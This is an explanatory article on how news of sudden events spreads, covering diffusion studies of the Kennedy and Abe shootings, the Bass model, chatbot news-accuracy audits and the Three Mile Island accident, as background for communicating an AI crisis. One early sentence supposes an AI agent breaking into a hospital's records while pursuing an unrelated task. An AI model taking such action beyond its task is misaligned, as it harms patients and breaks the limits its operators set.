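# How news of sudden events spreads, and how an AI crisis would be communicated

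## How the spread of sudden news is studied

News diffusion is the spread of awareness of an event through a population. Social scientists have measured it since 1945, usually by asking people soon after an event, such as a president's death or a satellite launch, when they heard about it and from whom. The related subject of crisis communication covers what organisations and officials say before, during and after a crisis, and the study of its effects. Both subjects bear on how people would learn that an artificial intelligence (AI) system had done something dangerous, or could now do it, and how accurate the first accounts would be. These have become practical questions for companies that build AI.

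### Events that people did not expect that day

A discontinuous event changes the situation abruptly, on a day when most people do not expect it. An earthquake can qualify even if seismologists were sure that the fault would slip within fifty years, because they did not know which day it would happen. A scheduled election does not qualify, however much it changes, because people know the date in advance.

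The degree of surprise affects how much people talk about news. Deutschmann and Danielson (1960), in *Diffusion of Knowledge of the Major News Story*, compared the news of President Eisenhower's light stroke in 1957 with the much less surprising news of Alaskan statehood in 1958. Of the people who had heard about the stroke, 76 per cent had talked about it with someone by the next day. The figure for Alaskan statehood was 54 per cent.

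AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, now run agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as browsing the web or running code. The term "AI incident" covers very different kinds of news. It means any event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or any finding about an AI system that calls for urgent action.

One possible AI crisis is a harmful act by a system, such as an agent breaking into a hospital's records while trying to finish an unrelated task. Particular people then have a grievance, the act has a start time, and people urgently need to know whether it is still going on.

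Another case is the discovery of a weakness in something people rely on, such as the encryption that protects bank payments. People may not have lost anything yet, and attackers could use the details if they were published in full. So it helps to distinguish notification, which means telling an affected party or authority privately, from public disclosure.

A jump in an AI model's ability is different again, because it may have no victims on the day it is announced and no clear moment when it happened. A lab may learn only over days of testing that a new model can do what the last one could not, and outsiders have to rely on others to interpret the result. The closest historical parallel is Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Deutschmann and Danielson's interviewers telephoned 83 people in Lansing, Michigan, a day and a half after the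 news, and 88 per cent knew about it. But a person could hear of the satellite within hours and never learn what such a powerful rocket meant for defence. Surveys of awareness do not measure whether people understand the implications of an event, which may be most of what matters for a jump in ability.

### From Roosevelt's death to DeFleur's review

The first study is usually credited to the sociologist Delbert Miller, who asked students at Kent State University in Ohio how they had learned of President Roosevelt's death in April 1945. Within an hour 90 per cent had heard the news, and 85 per cent got it by word of mouth. The few who heard it on the radio told seven people each on average, according to King, Glascock and Levitt's account of the study in *The Death of Osama bin Laden* (2013). Miller thought how fast the news spread depended on people's daily routines of meeting one another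 and on whether they had a radio or telephone within reach.

Deutschmann and Danielson wanted a study that depended less on one campus and one death. Because researchers cannot schedule a survey for an unexpected event, they wrote a general questionnaire in advance, in the summer of 1957, and tested it on Sputnik. They then used it for Eisenhower's stroke, Alaskan statehood, and the launch of Explorer I, the first American satellite, telephoning people in Lansing, in Madison, Wisconsin, and in Palo Alto, California, about a day after each story broke. The six samples included 844 respondents.

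News of the stroke reached two-thirds of the Lansing sample by the first evening, in about ten hours. News of Explorer I reached about half of the samples in the three or four hours before people went to bed. It then stopped spreading until morning, and the share of people who knew reached about 90 per cent only on the second day. Across the six samples, 93 per cent had heard the news by the time they were interviewed.

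They found nearly the reverse of Miller's result on first sources, meaning the channel or person from which someone first heard the news. The media were the first source for 88 per cent of respondents, and other people for only 12 per cent. This fit poorly with a popular theory of the time, the "two-step flow" of Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld, in which news and influence pass from the media to well-informed "opinion leaders" and from them to everyone else. Two-thirds of the respondents talked about the news, but most had already heard it by then.

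Deutschmann and Danielson gave two reasons why their results differed so sharply from Miller's. Miller's students lived close together and often met, whereas their own respondents were scattered adults, and Roosevelt's death was a far bigger story. The Kennedy assassination suggests that a story's size alone can make news spread that fast. *Diffusion of News of Kennedy Assassination* (Greenberg, 1964) found that almost nine in ten of the people surveyed knew within an hour of the first announcement.

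By 1987 there were four decades of such studies, and Melvin DeFleur reviewed them in *The Growth and Decline of Research on the Diffusion of the News*. DeFleur drew out six generalisations:

1. As communications technology changed in the United States, so did first sources. Television became the most frequent, followed by radio and by newspapers, which are better for detail. Word of mouth still counted for some events.
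2. Most people get most news directly from the media, and the two-step flow does not describe how it reaches them.
3. News with serious consequences for many people spreads faster and further than less stirring news.
4. For events of that importance, word of mouth is still the most important first source.
5. The time of day at which a story breaks affects who or what tells people first, and how the news spreads afterwards. Newspapers matter in the morning, television in the evening, radio and conversation all day.
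6. Individual differences and social position shape which news people attend to, which media they use and whom they hear from.

The second and fourth are compatible because they concern different kinds of stories. In 1964, Greenberg compared eighteen news events and found a J-shaped curve. Word of mouth was common for stories that only a small circle cared about, such as a relative's exam result, rare for ordinary national news, and most common for events that nearly everyone heard of. A dramatic AI incident could start as a story that only specialists care about and become one that nearly everyone hears of within a day.

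The fifth is less certain. Deutschmann and Danielson looked at eight stories that broke between 7:25 a.m. and 10:55 p.m., and found almost no relation between the hour and the share of people who heard from radio and television combined. Where people are may matter more than the time of day. According to King and colleagues, a later review by Mayer, Gudykunst and others in 1990 concluded that people at work tend to hear major news from other people, while people at home tend to hear it from the media.

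DeFleur found little theory behind the six generalizations. They describe tendencies, but nobody could use them to predict what share of a city would know of an event after twenty minutes.

### Four kinds of evidence

Recall surveys, which ask people afterwards how and when they heard the news, are the only direct evidence on first sources in a whole population. However, they rely on memory, which can be wrong. The best-known warning about this concerns the shooting of George Wallace, the governor of Alabama, during the 1972 presidential campaign. Thomas Steinfatt and colleagues argued in 1973 that word of mouth had only seemed to be missing from the spread of that news because interviewers had asked too late. People who heard about the shooting from a colleague and then watched television for three hours probably remembered the television a week later, not the colleague.

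Deutschmann and Danielson had partly guarded against this. They telephoned people within about a day and asked everyone who named a broadcast or newspaper whether another person had pointed it out. They also conceded that their calls missed people who were out, who were more likely to have heard the news in conversation. Their figure of 12 per cent for word of mouth is therefore probably somewhat low, but forgetting would have to be very common to explain the gap between it and Miller's 85 per cent.

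Surveys also record times imprecisely. King and colleagues asked 325 American students when they had heard about the killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011, and gave them hour-long slots to choose from. President Obama spoke in the middle of one slot, so it is unclear whether students who chose that slot heard a rumour before he spoke or the confirmed news afterwards.

Digital records show when news was posted without relying on anyone's memory. For example, a timestamp shows that a former defence secretary's chief of staff posted on Twitter that bin Laden was dead at 10:25 p.m. Eastern time, seventy minutes before Obama announced it. Digitised archives extend the method to earlier events. *Characterizing information importance and the effect on the spread in various graph* (2017) charts mentions of "Lincoln" in American newspapers, which stay at a steady level until 15 April 1865, the day the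 president died. Such a count cannot show who read the newspapers. A stronger design combines records with a survey. *安倍元首相の銃撃および死亡ニュースの普及過程* (Lee, 2023), a study of how Japan heard of the shooting and death of the former prime minister Shinzo Abe, compares the times of news organisations' posts with a national survey made three days after the attack.

Official inquiries are the main source of evidence about the people involved in an event, such as the operator who saw the alarm or the official nobody telephoned. Investigators can often obtain logs and compel testimony, and can sometimes establish who knew what, and when, to the minute. But they write with hindsight, and a warning that looks obvious in a report may have been one of forty on someone's desk. Inquiries also tend to include little about how the public heard the news.

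Experiments can isolate a cause, which none of the other evidence does well. For instance, researchers show comparable groups different versions of a company's statement and compare how much each group trusts the company. Because the participants are reading about a crisis that does not threaten them, readers can be more confident about the direction of an effect than about its size.

### The diffusion curve and the standard model

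The diffusion curve plots the share of people who have heard the news against the time since the first report. The hearing rate is the share of people still unaware of the news who hear it in the next minute. The curve can flatten while the hearing rate rises. Once 95 per cent of a town knows, for example, the curve is nearly flat because hardly anyone remains to hear, but the hearing rate among the last 5 per cent may be higher than ever.

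The standard model joins them in one equation:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of the population who know, and dF/dt is how fast it is growing. The factor 1 − F is the share who do not know yet. The term p is the effect of the media, which gives every uninformed person the same chance of hearing the news in each minute, early or late. The term qF is the effect of word of mouth, which is zero at the start, when nobody knows the news, and grows with the number of people who know. The sum p + qF is the hearing rate. Marketing researchers call the equation the Bass model, after Frank Bass, who used it in 1969 to forecast sales of new appliances.

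If the media alone reach 2 per cent of the uninformed each minute, so that p is 0.02 and q is zero, half the population knows after 35 minutes and 70 per cent after an hour. The curve is steepest at the start. If word of mouth is added, with q at 0.06, half the population knows after 20 minutes and 97 per cent after an hour, as the share of the uninformed who hear each minute rises from 2 per cent to nearly 8. This curve starts slowly, steepens and then levels off, the S shape that appears whenever q is larger than p.

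The model also relates the shape of the curve to where people first hear the news. If everyone eventually hears, the share who hear first from the media is (p/q) ln(1 + q/p), which depends only on the ratio of q to p. Deutschmann and Danielson's figure of 88 per cent implies that q is about 0.3 times p. At most 15 per cent of Miller's students heard first from the media, which implies that q is at least about twenty times p.

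The Wallace problem matters because a fairly modest lapse of memory can change the shape of the curve that the model predicts. If 20 in every 100 of Deutschmann and Danielson's respondents had credited a broadcast with what a neighbour told them, the true media share would be 68 per cent, and q would be slightly larger than p instead of less than a third of it.

The old surveys show some of the equation's limits. Because p and q are fixed, it can't represent the overnight pause in diffusion that Deutschmann and Danielson found in all their samples. It also has F rise to 1, whereas they suspected that a small part of the public was almost unreachable by news of this sort. Finally, it assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, which is more reasonable for a campus than for a country.

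Social media also make p and q harder to separate. Among the students in King and colleagues' study, 40 per cent first learned of bin Laden's death on a social networking site, compared with 18 per cent from television and 15 per cent face to face. A post from a broadcaster's account counts towards p and a post from a friend counts towards q, but a broadcaster's post shared by a friend belongs partly to each. Estimates of p and q from recent events are therefore less reliable, even where the curve itself is well measured.

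### What to say, as distinct from how fast word travels

The equation does not account for whether the news is true or what people do once they have it, which are questions that crisis communication researchers study. For example, Spence, Westerman and colleagues (2006), in *Gender and Age Effects on Information-Seeking after 9/11*, surveyed 1,329 people in three regions of the United States two to five days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They assumed that people in a crisis look for information to reduce their uncertainty, so they asked how useful each source had been. Women rated television and radio as more useful than men did, and men rated the internet higher than women did.

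People who receive a warning seldom act on it at once. They first check it and talk it over, for example by ringing a relative, looking out of the window or trying another channel. Researchers call this milling, and a clear message can shorten it. Organisations can also choose to report a failure before others do, which researchers call self-disclosure or "stealing thunder".

An organisation that discloses early will usually have to issue a first notice, the earliest statement about an incident, before the facts are complete. Diffusion research gives some idea of how little time there is to write one. After news on the scale of Kennedy's shooting, almost nine-tenths of the public would already have heard some version from somebody else by the time an organisation had spent an hour preparing its statement.

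## How people heard that Kennedy and Abe had been shot, 1963 and 2022

A gunman shot President John F. Kennedy in Dallas, Texas, on Friday 22 November 1963. Another gunman shot Shinzo Abe, Japan's longest-serving prime minister, during a campaign speech in the city of Nara on Friday 8 July 2022. Soon after each attack, researchers surveyed people to measure how fast the news had spread. In both surveys, the news had broken late in the morning, local time for the people surveyed. In 1963, someone away from home needed a radio, a television or another person to get the news. By 2022, most people carried a phone that could show them the news wherever they were, yet the news about Kennedy reached more people in its first hour.

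### Kennedy: half heard from another person

Greenberg, then at Stanford University, ran a telephone survey over four days in a northern California city of about 200,000 people. Interviewers took names at regular intervals from the telephone directory, found 560 working numbers and completed 419 interviews. The sample resembled the city's census profile in sex, age, marital status and occupation. It left out people without telephones, who probably heard the news later.

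Of the 419 people, 367 heard about the shooting before Kennedy's death was announced an hour later. Half of them first heard from another person, and the rest from radio or television. The other 52 heard nothing until after the announcement, and 68 per cent of them first heard from another person.

How people heard the news depended heavily on where they were. Among early hearers, three-quarters of those at work heard from another person, usually a colleague, compared with only a third of those at home, where a television was often within reach. Seventy per cent of professionals heard from someone else, against 45 per cent of manual workers, a difference Greenberg attributed to professionals having more people around them.

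Some people heard the news from strangers. Of the 36 respondents who were out, for instance shopping or driving, and heard from another person, 64 per cent (only about 23 people) heard from someone they did not know. Including respondents who heard from strangers at work, the total was about 38, or 9 per cent of the whole sample. Greenberg thought an event of this size had led strangers to tell each other the news, which they rarely do on an ordinary day.

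People who heard from someone else went to a radio or television as soon as they could, to confirm the story and to learn more, and 84 per cent of the early hearers learned of Kennedy's death from a broadcast. Nielsen, a company that measures television audiences, found that sets were on in 45 per cent of American homes with a television just after the White House confirmed the death, and in 66 per cent by the early evening, according to Pew Research Center's *50 years ago, America turned on the television* (2013). People also kept talking. Only 2 per cent of Greenberg's respondents discussed the shooting with nobody that day, and a third discussed it with fifteen people or more.

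A national survey from the same week gave almost the same result as Greenberg's study of one Californian city. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned 1,384 Americans. *America Rebounds* (Smith, Rasinski and Toce, 2001) reports that 49 per cent first heard from another person, 36 per cent face to face and 13 per cent by telephone, and 47 per cent from television or radio. Greenberg had warned that the pattern would probably have been different at 8 a.m. or 8 p.m. But the news broke in the early afternoon on the East Coast, so the Californian result did not depend on the hour at which people there heard it.

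### Abe: television and phones got there first

The gunman shot Abe at about 11:31 a.m. NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, put a bulletin on screen at 11:42 and interrupted its programme 16 seconds later. It posted the news on Twitter at 11:43, and the commercial channels ran bulletins between 11:46 and 11:56.

Three days later Lee, a media researcher at Keio University, surveyed 1,100 people aged 15 to 69 through an online panel. Over the following four days, 311 Keio students answered a similar questionnaire posted on their course web pages. The table compares their first sources of the news with those in the national Kennedy survey.

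| First source (per cent) | Kennedy, US adults | Abe, Japanese adults | Abe, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 24 | 43 | 9 |
| Radio | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| Internet | none | 40 | 60 |
| Another person | 49 | 12 | 30 |
| Other, or had not heard | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Most of the adults who first heard online did so through news portals and apps such as Yahoo News and LINE News, which were the first source for 30.5 per cent of all the adults. News organisations' own apps and sites accounted for less than 2 per cent. The "Another person" category includes calls and private messages. Only four of the 1,100 adults heard from a stranger.

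The change in how people heard was largest at work. In Greenberg's study of the Kennedy shooting, three-quarters of those who heard early and were at work heard from another person. In Japan in 2022, 16 per cent of people at work or school heard that way, while 49 per cent heard through the internet and 31 per cent from television. By then office workers had phones at their desks, so they no longer depended on other people for the news as those without a radio had in 1963.

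In 2022, about half of the Japanese adults who knew of Abe's shooting still passed the news on to family, friends or colleagues, but only 12 per cent of adults first heard of it that way. Lee's explanation is that most of the people they told already knew. Even if everyone who passed on the news told just one person, about three in four of those conversations must have been with someone who had already heard. King and colleagues found something similar among American students in 2011. About 60 per cent first heard of Osama bin Laden's death through text messages, news sites or social networks, but those who passed it on mostly did so face to face.

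Unlike the adults, the students in Lee's survey most often heard first from Twitter (27 per cent), but only two of the 311 posted about the shooting there and none reposted anything. They also heard from other people more often than the adults did, with 18 per cent told face to face by someone they knew and 10 per cent told by private message. Nearly as many students were at home as were on campus or at a part-time job, but only 20 per cent of those at home heard from television.

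### How quickly people heard

The hearing rate, the share of people still unaware who hear in the next minute, makes the two events easier to compare. Its average over a period is

hearing rate = ln(U₁/U₂) / t

where U₁ is the share of people unaware at the start, U₂ is the share unaware at the end, and t is the length of the period in minutes. For example, 46.3 per cent of Lee's adults knew by noon, 18 minutes after the first bulletin, so 53.7 per cent did not. The logarithm of 1/0.537 is 0.62, and dividing by 18 gives 0.035. On average, about 3.5 per cent of the people who had not yet heard did so in each of those minutes.

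Researchers, including Lee, often quote Greenberg's figures for Kennedy as 70 per cent of people had heard after 30 minutes and 90 per cent after 45. On those figures, the hearing rate was 0.040 per minute for the first half hour and 0.073 for the next 15 minutes. Word of mouth should produce a rise like this, because more and more people can pass on the news.

The rise in the hearing rate comes from a mistake about whom the percentages describe. Greenberg's 70 and 90 per cent are shares of the 367 early hearers, not of all 419 respondents. Early hearers are by definition those who heard within an hour, so leaving out the slowest eighth of the sample makes the number of unaware people fall to zero at 60 minutes, and the hearing rate has to climb as that point approaches. Among all 419 respondents, about 61 per cent knew after 30 minutes, 79 per cent after 45 and 88 per cent after an hour.

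| Group | Minutes since the first report | Share who knew by the end (per cent) | Hearing rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, California | 0 to 30 | 61 | 0.032 |
| | 30 to 45 | 79 | 0.040 |
| | 45 to 60 | 88 | 0.036 |
| | 60 to 105 | 96 | 0.027 |
| Abe, adults | 0 to 18 | 46 | 0.035 |
| | 18 to 48 | 62 | 0.011 |
| | 48 to 108 | 74 | 0.006 |
| | 108 to midnight | 95 | 0.003 |
| Abe, students | 0 to 18 | 25 | 0.016 |
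| | 18 to 48 | 54 | 0.016 |
| | 48 to 78 | 72 | 0.016 |
| | 78 to 108 | 81 | 0.014 |

On the corrected figures, the rate for Kennedy was roughly steady for an hour and then fell a little. The small rise and fall within that hour may be due to rounding, because Greenberg gave only round figures such as "nearly 90 per cent". If the true figure for the early hearers at 45 minutes was 87 per cent, the two middle rates become 0.032 and 0.044. History of Information's *The Assassination of John F. Kennedy* quotes a separate estimate by Howard Rosenberg and Charles Feldman that 68 per cent of Americans knew within half an hour of the shots. That implies a rate of 0.038, which supports the general level.

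News of the two shootings spread at about the same speed at first, then slowed in Japan. In California the rate was still 0.036 at the end of the first hour, whereas among Japanese adults it had dropped by two-thirds after the first 18 minutes and kept falling. An hour after the shots, 88 per cent of Greenberg's sample had heard, compared with 61.5 per cent of Lee's adults.

### Why the rate held up in 1963

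In the standard model of news diffusion, the hearing rate rises as more people know. If half the population hears first from other people, as in 1963, then q in that model must be about 2.5 times p, and the last person to hear should face a hearing rate 3.5 times that of the first. The rate in Greenberg's data is steady, which may look like evidence against word of mouth.

The likely reason is that people differ in how easy they are to reach, which the model does not account for. Someone sitting by a radio hears in the first few minutes. Once such people have heard, those still unaware are harder to reach, which lowers the average rate at which they hear the news. In Greenberg's sample, 34 per cent of late hearers were out when the news reached them, compared with 21 per cent of early ones. Word of mouth raised the rate, because by then nearly everyone the late hearers met already knew. That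 would also explain why they were more likely than early hearers to learn from another person. The two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out, though Greenberg did not measure either directly.

### Why it fell in 2022

Among Japanese adults there was much less word of mouth to offset the same loss of easy-to-reach people. The overall rate at which people hear can fall even if each person's chance of hearing stays the same. For example, if 65 per cent of adults pay close attention to news and have a constant 6 per cent chance of hearing in each minute, while the other 35 per cent pay little attention and have a constant 0.26 per cent chance, the shares of all adults who know by noon, 12:30, 1:30 p.m. and midnight would be 45, 65, 73 and 95 per cent. Lee's adults reached 46, 62, 74 and 95 per cent. In this example the overall rate falls only because the attentive people hear early, so most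 of those who have yet to hear are inattentive.

A good fit is unsurprising with three adjustable numbers and only four points to match, and real audiences do not divide neatly into two groups. But Lee has direct evidence that attention to news mattered. Respondents rated how often they watched television news on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (every day). The average was 4.1 among people who heard about the shooting within about an hour, 3.6 among those who heard later that day, 2.4 among those who heard on a later day, and 1.9 among those who had not heard at all. Use of news portals followed the same order.

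Twenty-eight of the 1,100 adults, or 2.5 per cent, still did not know three days later that someone had shot Abe. They also talked about news less than anyone else in the survey, so word of mouth did not reach them either. Some may have clicked the wrong answer, as two other respondents apparently did when they said they had heard "four days later", which was impossible on the day of the survey. Still, everyone in Greenberg's Kennedy sample had heard, nearly all of them within about three hours. The last to hear was aboard a ship in the Pacific and found out after eight hours.

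The students started more slowly than the adults but overtook them within an hour and a half, and all eventually heard. Their rate hardly changed during that hour and a half. The standard model predicts a steady rate if everybody relies on the media and has the same chance of hearing in each minute, and students who all check their phones from time to time may come close to that. The students also heard from other people more than twice as often as the adults did, so word of mouth may have been holding the rate up, as it seems to have done in California. Lee's data cannot separate these explanations.

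### How far to trust the reported times

People reported all of these times from memory. The adults in Lee's survey chose from a list of times in half-hour steps, so "about noon" could mean anything from 11:45 to 12:15. The questionnaire also said that reports had begun at about 11:30, which may have drawn some answers towards that time. So many people misread the 24-hour clock that Lee had to convert answers such as "1:00" to 1 p.m.

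The adults' rate still falls after a fairly harsh correction for this. If everyone heard 15 minutes later than they reported, the first three rates become 0.019, 0.011 and 0.006, a fall of about two-thirds, though the first is then much lower than the first Kennedy rate. The Kennedy times have the opposite error, because Greenberg counted from about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time, when the gunman fired, and broadcasters needed some minutes to report the shots. Counting from five minutes later raises the first Kennedy rate from 0.032 to 0.038, which makes the Kennedy pattern even flatter.

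Some respondents misremembered or misunderstood what they had heard. In Lee's survey, 15 per cent of adults said they had known by about 4 p.m. that Abe was dead. But doctors did not confirm the death until 5:03 p.m., and NHK was the first to report it, at about 5:46. From 12:03, news organisations had been reporting that Abe was in "cardiopulmonary arrest", a phrase Japanese media use for someone who has no heartbeat or breathing but has not yet been pronounced dead by a doctor. Lee thinks many people took this to mean that Abe had died.

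The samples also differ. Greenberg interviewed people in one American city by telephone, while Lee recruited adults across Japan from an online panel, which probably overstates how many people heard through the internet. Lee's panel included nobody over 69, so it may also understate how many heard from television. Kennedy was a sitting president, whereas Abe had left office in 2020, and news about a serving leader might spread faster. These differences make it risky to attribute the whole gap in speed to phones, but they can hardly explain why the share of people at work who heard from somebody else fell from 75 to 16 per cent.

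### Where people turn for breaking news now

No survey of this kind yet covers an event of similar size in 2026, so recent evidence is about people's habits. In December 2025, Pew asked 3,560 American adults where they go first to learn more once a story has broken (St. Aubin, 2026, *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?*). The question was about how people check the news rather than how they first hear it. Thirty-six per cent named their preferred news organisation, 28 per cent a search engine, 19 per cent social media, 5 per cent friends, family or acquaintances, and 1 per cent an AI chatbot.

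In 2018, 54 per cent had named a news organisation, but Pew offered different answers that year, including news aggregators, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The gap between age groups is clearer because it comes from a single survey. Among people aged 65 and over, 59 per cent turn first to a news organisation and 6 per cent to social media. Among those under 30, 14 per cent turn first to a news organisation, 41 per cent to a search engine and 31 per cent to social media. A company that spoke only to broadcasters during a crisis would therefore reach many older people directly, but most younger people through search results or other people's posts.

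Other countries have moved the same way. The annual *Digital News Report* from the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute (2026) is based on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Social media and video networks have become the most widely used route to news of any kind. They reach 54 per cent of people, compared with 52 per cent for television and 51 per cent for news organisations' own sites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). These margins are small, and it may matter more that each route fails to reach nearly half the public.

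Chatbots are still a minor source of news, but their use is growing. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that the share of people who use them for news in a given week rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year. It was 17 per cent in the youngest age group and 5 per cent in the oldest. Only 1 per cent of people called chatbots their main source of news. Of those who use chatbots for news, 35 per cent use them to get the latest stories, which is three or four in every hundred of all people. Another use is asking follow-up questions, which 42 per cent do, and 33 per cent ask whether a source is reliable.

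This suggests that chatbots matter mostly after people have heard the news. People usually have to ask a chatbot a question first, whereas a bulletin or phone alert reaches people who had no idea anything was wrong. Someone who has just seen an alarming headline might well ask a chatbot whether it is true, much as Greenberg's respondents went to find a radio.

Many people also read AI-written answers without opening a chatbot, because search engines place summaries above their results. The Reuters Institute notes that Google turns off these summaries for some kinds of news search, particularly on breaking stories, and shows news reports instead. Google still provides summaries for background questions. Someone who searched for news of a weakness in encryption might see only news reports, while someone who asked what it meant for their bank account might get a summary.

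### How accurate chatbots are about the news

AI companies train chatbots on text collected weeks or months earlier, so a chatbot can answer a question about this morning's events only by searching the web. In the first hour of a story, little has been published, and part of it is wrong. The tests so far mostly cover easier questions.

For the European Broadcasting Union's (EBU's) *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The EBU (2025) reported that 20 per cent of the answers had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems of some kind in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. AI companies have since replaced the models behind these products, so the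 figures are a better guide to the kinds of error to expect than to how common they are now.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, runs a more demanding test that uses false claims already spreading. In its August 2025 audit, chatbots repeated such claims in about 35 per cent of answers. Anthropic's Claude did best, at 10 per cent, while Perplexity worsened most, from none in 2024 to 46 per cent, as Euronews (2025) reported. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 on ten false claims about topics in the news, and they repeated the claims more than 28 per cent of the time. The claims change between audits, so the lower figure may reflect easier claims as well as better chatbots.

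A later test had more encouraging results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted, such as the claim that Ukraine, rather than Russia, had damaged a historic Ukrainian monastery in June. NPR's reporter, Huo, found that the chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. However, the newest story dated from July, and NPR published its results at the end of August. By then NewsGuard had written fact-checks of the claims, and a chatbot searching the web could have found reporting that did not exist on the first day.

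Chatbots can also give wrong answers about facts that officials have already settled and published. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, researchers asked seven chatbots and AI search tools practical questions about voting. In October, 13.9 per cent of the answers were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones, which could have led a voter to register too late. Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

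A test by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) came closer to the conditions of a breaking story. Its staff asked chatbots about fake images and false claims then circulating online, including claims about wars, before and after Full Fact published its articles on them. Several models gave false information even after the articles were published. An organisation in a crisis therefore cannot assume that chatbots will answer correctly once it has published an accurate statement.

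## The Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which began early on Wednesday 28 March 1979, was much harder to understand than the shootings of Kennedy and Abe, which people understood as soon as they heard of them. People could not see or smell radiation, few had instruments to measure it, and the engineers who did have measurements disagreed for days about what they meant.

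Metropolitan Edison (Met Ed) ran the plant, which stands on an island in the Susquehanna River, ten miles from Harrisburg, the state capital. According to the official narrative in Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a pump supplying water to the steam generators stopped at 36 seconds past 4 a.m., and the turbine shut down within two seconds. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and the operators cut back the emergency supply because they thought the reactor had too much water.

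Physics World's *Lessons from Three Mile Island* recounts that much of the uranium core had melted by about 7 a.m., though nobody realised it at the time. The accident was the most serious at an American commercial nuclear plant, but it did not kill or injure anyone, according to the federal regulator's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission's report is the main source on who knew what during the first five days. One of the commission's staff groups, the Task Force on the Public's Right to Information, examined what officials told reporters and how reporters used it.

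### Wednesday and Thursday: reassurances that did not last

Met Ed told the state's emergency agency about the accident at about 7 a.m. It also called the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The call reached an answering service because the office did not open until 7:45.

The public heard about the accident through a pop music station in Harrisburg. Its traffic reporter picked up radio chatter about police and firefighters gathering near the plant, and the news director called Met Ed, whose spokesman said that the public was in no danger. The station broadcast the story at 8:25, and the Associated Press sent it across the country at 9:06. The mayor of Harrisburg learned of the emergency a few minutes later, when a radio station in Boston called to ask what the city was doing about it.

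Met Ed's own staff misjudged the damage. Some temperature sensors in the core read above 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit that morning, but engineers dismissed them as faulty. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel later caught fire inside the reactor building, and people in the control room attributed the jump in pressure to an electrical fault.

Met Ed was more confident in public than its evidence allowed. The President's Commission found no systematic cover-up, but concluded that on the first day the company had tried to play down the accident despite substantial evidence that it was serious. Time reported that when reporters pressed Walter Creitz, the company's president, about radiation, he admitted he did not know. A state engineer gave the first estimate, 1 millirem per hour downwind of the plant. By mid-afternoon Creitz was giving a figure of 2 to 3 millirems per hour at the edge of the site.

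William Scranton, the lieutenant governor, passed on Met Ed's assurances that morning. By the afternoon, according to Time, he was warning the press that the accident was more complicated than the company had first suggested, and that the company had given conflicting information.

On Thursday an NRC inspector told a news conference that the danger to people outside the plant was over. That evening a sample of the reactor's cooling water showed far more core damage than the inspectors had expected, and at about 10 p.m. one of them called the governor's office to report it. In two days, the company and the regulator had each reassured the state prematurely.

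Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant who covered the accident as a young professor, argues in *Tell It Like It Is* (2006) that, to avoid this, the first statement should be cautious enough for later ones to bring better news. The Pennsylvania health department did this when it warned that radioactive iodine would probably turn up in local milk, then said that it might, and declared the milk safe only after repeated tests. By then, Sandman says, almost everyone believed the department.

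### Friday: the reading of 1,200 millirems

On Friday morning, plant staff were moving radioactive gas between tanks, and some of it leaked. At about 8 a.m., a helicopter they had sent up to measure the release recorded 1,200 millirems per hour at 130 feet above the vent stack where the gas was escaping.

A millirem is a unit of radiation dose. Americans at the time received roughly 100 a year from natural sources, so a person on the ground exposed to 1,200 millirems per hour would have received about twelve years' worth in an hour. But the gas thinned out as it drifted, so the dose in the nearest town was far lower.

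At the NRC's headquarters in Bethesda, Maryland, officials had heard that the plant's waste gas tanks were full and might be releasing their contents continuously. They asked Lake Barrett, a staff member, to work out what dose that would give people nearby. He calculated 1,200 millirems per hour at ground level. Within seconds, somebody passed on a report of a 1,200 reading at the plant.

The officials took the second number as confirmation of the first, but nobody in the room knew where the helicopter had been. The tanks were not full, as the narrative on Three Mile Island Alert explains, and the gas had not come from them.

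Harold Denton, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, told a colleague named Collins to inform the state that senior officials recommended an evacuation. Collins called Oran Henderson, director of the state's emergency agency, and recommended moving people as far as ten miles downwind. Collins seems to have chosen the distance on his own. Henderson's agency alerted the counties, and a county official went on the radio to warn people that they might be ordered to leave.

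The warning had gone straight from Bethesda to the state's emergency managers, but the people who could correct it had to get through on jammed telephone lines. The staff at the plant knew where the helicopter had taken the reading, and so did Thomas Gerusky, who ran the state's radiation bureau. Gerusky spoke to an NRC official at the plant, who agreed that there was no need for an evacuation. He then tried to call Governor Richard Thornburgh, but the lines were busy, so he went to the governor's office in person.

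Governor Thornburgh soon reached the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who said that an evacuation was unnecessary but that people downwind might stay indoors for a while. Thornburgh then advised everyone within ten miles to stay inside. At about 11:40, more than three and a half hours after the helicopter's reading, Hendrie called back and apologised for the staff's mistake.

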